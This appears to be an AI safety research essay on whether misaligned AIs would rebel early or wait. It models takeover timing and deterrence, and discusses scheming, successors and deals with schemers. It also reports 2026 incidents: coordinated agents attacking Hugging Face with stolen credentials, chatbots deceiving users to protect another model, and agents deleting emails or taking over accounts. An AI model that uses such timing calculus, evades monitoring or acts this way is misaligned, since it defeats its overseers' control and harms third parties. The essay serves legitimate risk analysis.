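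Some rebels have seen value in failing. Henning von Tresckow, a leading figure in the German plot, reportedly urged that the attempt go ahead whatever the consequences, because showing the world that Germans had resisted mattered more than whether it worked. A rebel who sees failure this way has a negative *c*, and if *c* is negative enough, will act with almost no hope of success.

Acting early might also be bad for the AI itself. In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Carlsmith writes that an AI might hold back because it dislikes the prospect of a failed takeover, or the steps a takeover requires, such as lying or killing. A developer could try to strengthen either dislike through training. Carlsmith also considers how satisfied the AI would be with its best harmless alternative. In the act-or-wait model, this satisfaction adds to the value of not acting, and the AI may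 risk losing it if an attempt fails.

Carlsmith also argues that the classic case for AI risk depends heavily on an AI that could take over very easily and in many different ways. For such an AI, *p* is close to 1 and exceeds almost any *W*, so the danger to its other copies gives it no reason to wait, and correlated exposure can deter only an AI whose attempt might well fail.

### Instances that care about later outcomes

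The model assumes that an instance cares about what happens after its own task ends. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, treats something similar as a requirement for scheming, by which he means performing well in training in order to gain power later. To scheme, an AI must know that it is in training and care about results beyond the episode, which is roughly the period whose results training rewards or penalises. It must also conclude that performing well now will give it, or other AIs, more power to pursue what it cares about.

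Training doesn't directly produce concern for later results, and it penalises such concern whenever the model gives up reward to act on it, but the concern might arise anyway. For example, a model given five minutes to solve a mathematical problem might still care whether somebody solves it afterwards. Carlsmith's rough personal estimate was a 25 per cent chance of scheming in a model that is somewhat better than human, pursues goals, understands its situation, and has gone through the standard training of the time.

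Whether an AI waits also depends on how far ahead it cares and how ambitious it is. If it cares only about the next six months and cannot escape for at least a year, it gains nothing by waiting. Carlsmith imagines a model that could make a dozen paperclips before its developer stops it, or behave well for a small chance of making 10<sup>70</sup> of them after a takeover. A model that wants as many paperclips as possible would wait, while a model that wants at least one would probably make its dozen now. The second model would reveal itself early, but by doing something much smaller than a takeover.

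Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that misalignment in current models increasingly resembles a concern with doing well in training and tests, and calls models with this concern fitness-seekers. A common kind cares only about the reward for its current task, so it gains nothing when another copy succeeds and has no reason to wait for a better opportunity in a later task. It would readily report another copy's misconduct if it were rewarded for doing so.

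For an instance like this, *W* and the threshold are both zero, whatever the developer would do to the other copies. It will cheat whenever cheating seems to offer more than honest work. This description fits the ExploitGym agents fairly well.

Some fitness-seekers would care about exposure. One that wants its developer to keep using it might hide another instance's misconduct, because discovery could lead the developer to retrain or withdraw the whole model. In an essay on distant incentives, Redwood Research suggests that a reward-seeking AI might help with a later takeover because it expects a reward for helping. A model that seems to care only about its current score may therefore have some reason to protect the prospects of others.

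There is some evidence that models act to protect things beyond their own task. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a study in which chatbots defied orders and deceived users when asked to delete another model. But a chatbot that protects another model when asked to delete it might not think of its own copies when it has a chance to cheat. And if it did value its copies, it might break rules to protect them instead of behaving well for their sake.

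### Copies with different aims

An instance that cares about the distant future may still have a different aim from the other copies. It may have picked up its aim from its own context, or its aim may be indexical, such as wanting to be the copy in control.

Carlsmith notes that a model's idea of its own identity therefore matters. Developers often copy a model and run it on different machines during training, which may affect what it comes to see as itself. A model that identifies with all its copies has much more to lose from exposure than one that identifies with a single run. Hubinger expected copies with self-centred aims to cooperate fairly well anyway, but a copy that hopes to benefit alone would have to trust the others to keep a bargain.

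Suppose an instance expects only a quarter of later successes to serve its own aim. Its *W* falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and even with *k* at 0.1 its threshold is only about 9 per cent. If it fails, most of the loss falls on copies whose aims it does not share. Those copies might have preferred to wait, but they could not stop it unless they were in contact with it.

### What the AI expects its developer to do

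The calculation uses the *k* that the AI expects, not the true one. Suppose the AI expects half of its possible failures to bring a severe response, with *k* at 0.1, and the other half to have no effect on its later chances. Its average *k* is then 0.55, and with *W* at 0.4 its threshold is 23 per cent. A developer that would respond severely every time loses much of the deterrent effect if the AI doubts that it will.

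A developer could try to remove the doubt by announcing its policy in advance. Later models may also learn from public accounts of what developers did. In 2026 those accounts described both a model family that OpenAI shut down and products that stayed in use, so a model that read them carefully might conclude that its commercial value would protect it.

Some commentators worried that OpenAI's shutdown of the research model would teach future models that if cheating on a test gets a model shut down, they might as well attempt something bigger. This is the old objection to punishing minor and serious crimes equally. But a model shut down for cheating usually loses only a few months of use, because developers soon retire research models anyway. OpenAI also kept this model's weights, so somebody could run it again. A model with goals that people might be willing to satisfy later still has something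 to lose from a much more harmful act.

### Replacement

Public models from OpenAI and Anthropic have typically stayed in use for about a year and a half, and recently for less. If developers retired models at a constant rate, with half retired after 18 months, only about 10 per cent would still be in use after five years. *W* is therefore 0.4 for an AI that expects an 80 per cent chance of success in 18 months, but only 0.08 if it has to wait five years for the same chance.

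With *W* at 0.08 and *k* at 0.1, the threshold is about 7 per cent. An AI with a 10 per cent chance of success now should wait if its better opportunity is 18 months away and act if that opportunity is five years away. The developer responds to failure equally severely in both cases.

Some people have argued that AIs facing replacement would rebel early, because further training might change their goals or their developer might abandon them for a better model. Such an AI would weigh how fast its chance of success was growing against the risk of being changed or replaced while it waited. Suppose that an attempt now has a 1 per cent chance of success and that this doubles every year. If the AI is two-thirds likely to survive each year with its goals intact, waiting a year raises its overall chance of success by a third. If it is only 40 per cent likely to survive, waiting a year cuts that chance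 by a fifth, so it does better to act at once, even with only a 1 per cent chance of success.

New rivals whose goals conflict with the AI's give it a reason to act early, as the prospect of being replaced does. On this view, an AI that improves slowly has more reason to hurry than one that improves quickly, although its attempt is more likely to fail. Rivals might agree to share what they gain, which would make waiting more attractive, but each would have to trust the others to keep the agreement.

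An AI might prefer to pursue its aims through ordinary work or bargaining rather than attempt a takeover that will probably fail. The argument for early rebellion also assumes that the AI is rational about its own future, but even an AI that understands the world well might plan badly for itself. It might try to escape when waiting would serve it better, or miss a chance that it would have been better off taking.

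Human suspicion can also shorten the time an AI expects to have. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a possible security dilemma in which humans fear that an AI will gain the upper hand and the AI anticipates that they may try to shut it down. Similarly, Saklakov shows formally that if an AI would lose nothing by seizing control, humans who know this have reason to shut it down first, and no stable peace is possible.

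A threat to shut down a model can therefore encourage or discourage good behaviour, depending on what triggers the shutdown. If the developer will shut the model down only after a failed attempt, the threat lowers *k* and gives the AI a reason to behave. But the threat lowers *W* if the AI expects to be shut down regardless, and the AI then gains little by behaving well.

Exposure itself can put the remaining copies in this position. If one instance fails when *W* is 0.4 and *k* is 0.1, later chances are worth only 0.04 to the others. If another failure would remove nine-tenths of that value, any chance of success above about 4 per cent is worth taking. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a fictional case of this kind. In an earlier scenario by the same group, a company learned that its most capable model was misaligned and shut it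 down. In the new one, the model resists, because the group thinks it plausible that such a capable and misaligned model would not "go down without a fight".

The other copies can react this way only if they know about the exposure and can still act, so a developer has good reason to isolate them before they can find out.

### Successors that share the AI's goals

Hubinger argues that successive models will tend to share the same wrong goals. This is also his reply to the replacement argument, because an AI loses much less by being replaced if its successor will pursue similar goals.

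This can matter even when goals don't carry over reliably. Suppose the AI is only 10 per cent likely to last until a better opportunity, but its successor would have a 44 per cent chance of sharing its goals and would be equally able to succeed. *W* then rises from 0.08 to about 0.4. With *k* at 0.1, the threshold goes back up from 7 to 38 per cent, which removes the pressure to act early.

But this assumes that exposure would spoil the successor's chances too. The AI's own survival contributes only 0.08 of the 0.4, and the successor contributes the other 0.32. If the developer fixes the current model and trains the next one as planned, most of *W* survives a failed attempt. *k* is then about 0.82, and the threshold is 11 per cent. Shared goals can therefore give an AI more reason to wait, but they can also mean that it loses less if it fails, because another model may pursue the same goals.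 Which effect is stronger depends on whether the developer changes how it trains successors after catching the current model.

Carlsmith doubts that an AI would usually hold back for the sake of a later model. He imagines three successive models, of which only the last could escape. The first has a reason to behave well until then only if the last will share its goals, so keeping its own goals intact through training is not enough. It might shape the second model's goals, but it would need the skill and opportunity to do so under monitoring, and the second would have to do the same for the third. Or the developer's usual methods might produce similar goals in all three without any effort by the first.

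Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* gives several reasons why successors might not share an AI's goals. If the AI cares about itself in particular, a successor with the same kind of concern will care about itself, not the earlier AI. If many different goals lead to good performance in training, two models may end up with different ones largely by chance. Developers could make this more likely by deliberately changing the training data between models. An AI may also be unsure what it would value after more thought, and so unsure whether a successor would agree with it.

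The AI would also find it hard to give a successor its own goals. Its developer failed to align it despite working openly and with plenty of feedback, and the AI would have to work covertly and with much less feedback.

Some alignment researchers doubt that a model would care only about taking over, identify with later models, and stay quiet for several generations until one of them could succeed. They think the tendency to act covertly would change gradually from one model to the next, so people should see it well before models could take over. Others reply that if misaligned models had exactly the same goals, each would be willing to let a later one make the attempt. Researchers could then study only models too weak to hide their intentions, and those might differ in important ways from models that could hide them.

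The incidents of 2026 don't settle this question, because a shared habit of finishing tasks even when that harms other people would give a model little reason to sacrifice itself for a successor.

### Too weak to act and unlikely to last

Even an AI with very little to gain from waiting may not attempt an escape. Redwood Research defines an early misaligned AI as one with no more than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future, by itself or through a successor. Its *W* is therefore at most about 0.01, so almost any realistic opportunity would be worth taking, but it may not have one. In a fictional example set in 2028, such an AI finds security flaws in its data centre, but none offers a good enough chance to justify the risk of getting caught. It quietly sabotages safety research and never attempts a takeover, though its successor eventually carries one out.

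Replacement pressure thus makes the AI willing to act on a lower chance of success, but it does not create that chance. The sabotage also shows that an AI can act and wait at the same time. It may take small steps that are hard to notice while putting off anything that would clearly expose it.

Redwood Research proposes that developers offer such an AI a deal. The AI would reveal its misalignment, help with safety research and give up sabotage. In return, it would receive money to spend on harmless purposes of its own, through a foundation that represents its interests. Suppose the offer is worth 0.05 to the AI, on a scale where success is worth 1, and a failed attempt would forfeit it. An attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least about 5 per cent. The offer can therefore deter even an AI with almost no later chances that the developer could take away.

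Tests on current models also suggest that a model's behavior depends on the alternatives available to it. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* found that models generally preferred ethical ways of achieving their goals, but were willing to take harmful actions when the researchers had closed off the ethical ones. The situations were artificial, and preferring ethical methods is different from calculating that they bring better results.

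A deal requires the AI to trust its developer. Once an instance admits that it is misaligned, the developer has learned something about every copy and could retrain them all without giving the AI anything in return. By default, the AI would not remember the negotiation. The more reliably exposing one instance exposes the others, the more the AI risks by admitting misalignment, so a developer that wants such admissions has to make its promises unusually credible.

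## Do failed uprisings still predict early failures by AI?

A misaligned AI will often do better to wait than to act immediately. But a developer may be running millions of instances, and a single one that acts prematurely can give people a warning. Failed human uprisings suggest that somebody usually does act prematurely. Whether the same holds for copies of one model depends largely on how much the copies differ.

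### One early move among a million instances

Suppose that a developer runs *N* instances, and that each has the same small chance *p* of making a premature move, whatever the others do. The chance of at least one such move is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If a million instances each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of acting prematurely, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. If the risk of exposing the other copies makes each instance ten times less likely to act, that chance falls to 9.5 per cent. But if the developer then runs ten million instances, it returns to 63 per cent, so growth in the use of AI could cancel out even a strong deterrent.

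People also have to notice a premature move for it to serve as a warning. If they notice only half of these moves, the chance of a warning in the first case falls from 63 per cent to 39 per cent.

Human uprisings follow a similar pattern. A ruler with many enemies will probably have at least one who is unusually impatient or overestimates his own support. Castro's failed attack on the Moncada barracks was an early move of this kind.

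One argument for expecting early failures applies this reasoning to AIs that all secretly plan to rebel. It uses a simulation of a thousand AIs, each of which attacks once it believes it has prepared for long enough. The right preparation time is ten years, and the AIs' estimates are correct on average, with about two-thirds falling between eight and twelve years. The first attack still came most often after about 3.8 years, because the AI with the shortest estimate attacks first. With ten AIs, it came most often after about 7.5 years. The first attack had a fair chance of being well timed only with three AIs.

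In a second simulation, developers released the AIs one after another over five years, and the later ones were better at both planning and judging their own readiness. The median first attack came after 1.7 years, and the median attacker acted 7.6 years too early. The AIs with the worst judgement were released first, so they exposed the danger before the more capable ones arrived.

### When the copies share their judgement

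These calculations assume that each AI judges independently. Copies of one model have much the same judgement, so if one overestimates its chances, many others in its position would too.

Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that training has left every instance of a model willing to wait, and a 1 per cent chance that it has left each instance with a one-in-10,000 chance of moving early. The average rate is still one in a million. But with a million instances, the chance of any early move is now about 1 per cent instead of 63. If the model has the flaw, about 100 instances will move early.

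The thousand simulated AIs would also behave differently if they were copies. Suppose nine-tenths of the variance in their estimates comes from an error they all share, and a tenth from their separate circumstances. The first attack then comes about two years too early on average, compared with about six and a half years when the estimates are independent. But in about 2 per cent of cases, the shared error would be large enough for the typical copy to believe itself ready at least 3.8 years too soon, and many copies might attack at about the same time.

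Copies of a model still differ in their contexts, and context strongly affected how models behaved in Anthropic's reruns. Among millions of tasks, a few will probably mislead or tempt an instance into acting early when it would otherwise have waited. Differences in context can therefore provide some of the variety that people have because their minds are separate.

Developers also release many different models. If each of 20 models independently has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging its situation and acting too early, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. But if similar training makes the 20 models equivalent to only five independent ones, the chance is 23 per cent.

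### How far the Hugging Face agents differed

The ExploitGym runs of July 2026 show what many instances did when a few started something harmful. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the improvised message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

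Only a few per cent of the agents reached the board, but the others weren't necessarily better behaved. The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task, as perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's tasks are. Wijk and colleagues selected transcripts from agents that had used the board, so their figures can't be used to estimate how many others had a similar opportunity and ignored it.

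Agents on the board differed much less. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active there for at least four hours beforehand took part in the attack, although some may have done so only briefly. Participation was about 20 per cent until one agent showed that the attack could work, then rose rapidly. The decisions were clearly not independent. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

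A few agents did object. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data. A fourth vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the third dropped the idea.

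Wijk and colleagues looked for ethical reservations in samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so they have no full count of refusals. Based on the participation rate, though, at most about 50 of the 533 agents could have stayed out. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading for the investigation and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, so some of its accounts may be too charitable.

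No agent tried to warn a human. A search of all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task, some saw no way to do it, and some took their concerns to the board instead. Seven hundred human conspirators would have had trouble keeping the secret, because human plots often have informers. The Bolsheviks had one on their central committee. Copies with a shared disposition may be much less likely to include an informer. However, these agents had no obvious person to tell, so their silence is weak evidence about what instances would do if their developer gave them an easy way to report.

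Some agents risked their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to obtain information that only other agents could use. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, 97 wanted to learn about the scoring program and 21 expressed a wish to help the others, according to an automated classification that the investigators did not check in detail.

The deterrence argument requires, among other things, that instances care about other copies. But these agents seldom showed concern that an attack might expose the others. In one possible exception, an agent considered keeping a method to itself for a while, so that a "swarm" of agents using it would not prompt somebody to fix the weakness. It may have been thinking only of a software fix, but it recognised that other copies' actions could spoil its own chances, which is close to the reasoning that would make a more patient AI wait.

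### Misconduct in ordinary use

The Hugging Face agents were taking a hacking test. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked instead for misconduct that people had encountered while using AI for their own purposes. Besides scheming, they counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be misaligned without being covert, or the reverse.

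The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from X, dated between October 2025 and March 2026, that mentioned AI and a problem and included an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read these posts and their screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant that scheming-related behaviour was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary mistake. 895 posts scored at least 5, and merging reports of the same event left 698 incidents.

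Most of the evidence was moderate. The score was 5 for 516 incidents, 6 for 152, and higher for only 30, none of which scored 9. On a trial set of 52 posts, Claude's scores agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other. The model was therefore about as consistent as an expert, but neither the model nor the reviewers could confirm that a screenshot was genuine.

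In the only incident that scored 8, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. In other cases, an agent kept deleting emails after its user told it to stop, and an agent that had lost access to a chat service took over another agent's account. The study found no catastrophic incident.

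The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first screening increased by a factor of only 1.7, so an increase in general talk about scheming does not explain the whole rise. But people were also using more agents for more demanding work, and they may have become better at documenting what went wrong. Without knowing how many tasks the agents performed, nobody can calculate a rate of misconduct from these counts.

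The think tank's monthly count kept rising, and its monitoring project recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026). Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents the same month, and the publicity may have encouraged people to report their own. Eastern Eye (2026) put the total for the year at more than 1,600 and noted that most reports came from software developers. The project probably undercounts, because it only includes incidents that somebody notices, recognises as important and posts about on X.

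These counts show that instances in ordinary use often misbehave visibly and over small things. They are much weaker evidence about AIs that might be waiting for a better opportunity. An agent that deletes files may have misunderstood its instructions, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the more serious harms they found could have such explanations. An AI that was waiting would behave well in the meantime, so its user would have no misbehavior to post about.

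### The dispute over warning shots

People who expect warning shots often point out that intelligence does not guarantee good judgement. Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy, and some Nobel laureates in physics have believed in psychic powers. An AI might also be superb at mathematics and still misjudge how governments would respond to an attack. It could not easily test its predictions without giving itself away. If many AIs are misaligned, at least one will probably act on a bad prediction, and its failure will ruin the plans of the more careful ones. On this view, the failure need not be a catastrophe to have lasting effects, since the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for decades.

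But early failures may be less likely if the first advanced AIs are very alike, as Evan Hubinger argues they will be. AIs with the same wrong goals would have little reason to fear being replaced by one another, so they could wait and act together. A simultaneous attempt would be harder for people to defeat or reverse.

A critic replied that similarity between the AIs would not by itself remove the warnings, because unless their combined abilities jump suddenly, there should be a period when they try to deceive people and do it badly. The critic listed five ways a warning might arise and thought similarity made only one of them less likely. Hubinger also seemed to assume that any AI capable of deception could hide it.

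Hubinger answered that a developer would catch an incompetent deceiver during training and not release it. The critic would count that as a warning shot, so they disagreed partly about what the term meant. Another participant was thinking of events that kill somebody or cost millions of dollars, because only those would alarm people who ignore subtler evidence. The break-ins of 2026 would probably meet the critic's definition, but they would meet the stricter one only if the damage and repairs cost millions.

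Flawed AIs failed visibly many times in 2026, and to that extent the evidence supports the critic and the argument from poor judgement. Hubinger's main claim remains largely untested, because the Hugging Face agents were pursuing a test score and were not waiting to take control. But the agents' behaviour does make one part of his argument more plausible, since hundreds of instances that were supposed to work alone began acting together within days, although they quarrelled, confused one another's identities and made mistakes.

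Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that there may be warning shots but doubt they will be clear. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the 2025 online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence will not destroy a tenth of the planet. AIs weak enough to be safe may therefore never do anything clearly alarming. By 2025, models had already tried to escape in laboratory tests, and most people had dismissed it, partly because it happened rarely and in contrived situations.

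Yudkowsky and Soares expect any disaster that people survive to come from an AI much less capable than the AIs the two worry about most. A developer could then blame a human who misused it, or conclude that the AI had been too stupid and that a smarter one would fix the problem. They compare this with the COVID pandemic, when the possibility of a laboratory origin did not lead governments to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

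They also doubt that developers could learn enough from a warning. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA identified the probable causes and redesigned the spacecraft. When an AI misbehaves, by contrast, its developer mostly retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

Their predictions fit parts of 2026 well. Both OpenAI and Anthropic at first treated misconduct by their models as mainly a technical or operational problem. Outside readers also disagreed about what the incidents meant. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* listed scheming among the behaviours in the summer's incidents, while the investigations mostly found agents persisting with a task. But developers also paused training, locked away models and let outsiders examine the records, and reruns showed which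 facts and instructions changed a model's conduct. This is more than retraining and hoping, but it falls short of NASA's understanding of a rocket because it does not explain what in the weights produced the conduct.

### What a quiet period shows

If an AI has good reason to wait, people should draw weaker conclusions from the absence of an attempt. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is strategically misaligned, meaning that it has a long-term aim contrary to its developer's intentions and chooses when to act on it. A well-aligned model, for simplicity, never makes an attempt. Let *d* be the chance that people would see an attempt within a year if the model were strategically misaligned. After a year without one, the chance that it is strategically misaligned becomes

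0.2(1 − *d*) / (1 − 0.2*d*).

If *d* is 80 per cent, the quiet year lowers the chance from 20 to about 5 per cent. If deterrence has reduced *d* to 30 per cent, the same quiet year lowers it only to about 15 per cent, so the developer has much less reason to relax.

People may also miss an attempt. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that AI's abilities have grown faster than people's ability to detect a loss of control. If a strategically misaligned model were 80 per cent likely to make an attempt but people would notice only half of such attempts, *d* would be 40 per cent. A year with no detected attempts would then leave the chance of strategic misalignment at about 13 per cent. Better monitoring makes the absence of detected attempts more reassuring, even if the monitoring never catches anything.

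A second quiet year may add little evidence. If the model's decision each year were independent, with *d* at 30 per cent, two quiet years would reduce the chance to about 11 per cent. But an AI that waited last year because it had too much to lose from exposure will probably wait this year for the same reason. Then the chance stays near 15 per cent, however many quiet years follow, until something changes the AI's prospects. Millions of quiet instances are similarly poor evidence if they all apply the same judgement, because they amount to only a few independent observations.

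EleutherAI, a research group, used a different kind of model and reached a less pessimistic conclusion. The model simulates AI labour that helps build later AI, and divides that labour into work that supports human oversight and work that undermines it. The undermining work also weakens monitoring, but usually not enough to hide its own growth, so observed misconduct tends to rise with actual misconduct. The signal is imperfect because every simulated path on which people keep control looks almost the same as one on which they lose it, although many of the bad paths look clearly worse.

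The difference comes mainly from how the AIs misbehave. In EleutherAI's simulation, they undermine oversight continuously, which leaves traces. An AI that behaves well until a single large takeover attempt may leave none beforehand. An absence of warning signs is therefore stronger evidence against gradual misconduct than against a planned takeover.

### What carries over from human history

Failed uprisings still give some reason to expect early failures by AI. They are a fair guide to AIs that, like the more reckless plotters, misjudge their position, care little about what happens later, or want something they can get right away. The incidents of 2026 mostly involved AIs of roughly this kind.

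History is a weaker guide to an AI that understands its position and could wait. A ruler's opponents differed in courage, patience and judgement, so there was a good chance that one of them would act too soon. Copies of a model vary much less, and each has a reason to protect the others' prospects if it cares about them. Deliberate early attempts may therefore be rarer than among humans. They need not be very rare, since unusual contexts and large numbers of copies both make an early attempt more likely, and an AI that expects to be replaced has less to gain by waiting.

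When an attempt occurs, a developer can learn more from it than a ruler could learn from one captured plotter, because investigators can rerun the model. But deterrence makes the attempt less likely to have been part of a long-term plan, because a patient schemer would probably have waited. Suppose a model without such a plan has a 5 per cent chance each year of doing something that looks like an escape attempt, through recklessness or confusion. With the same 20 per cent starting point, an apparent attempt raises the chance of strategic misalignment to 80 per cent if *d* is 80 per cent, but only to 60 per cent if *d* is 30 per cent. Even if the cause is an ordinary fault, every copy of the model may have it.

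The absence of attempts is less reassuring with AI than with human rebels, so developers have more reason to look for misalignment in other ways. EleutherAI recommends preserving old models and the settings in which people used them, so that investigators can apply newer audits to them. It found signs in Anthropic's published results that newer audits uncover misconduct in a model that older ones had missed. Developers could also give every instance a simple way to report other instances. A lack of reports would be hard to interpret, but a single report could warn developers before an uprising, as an informer did for the tsar's police.
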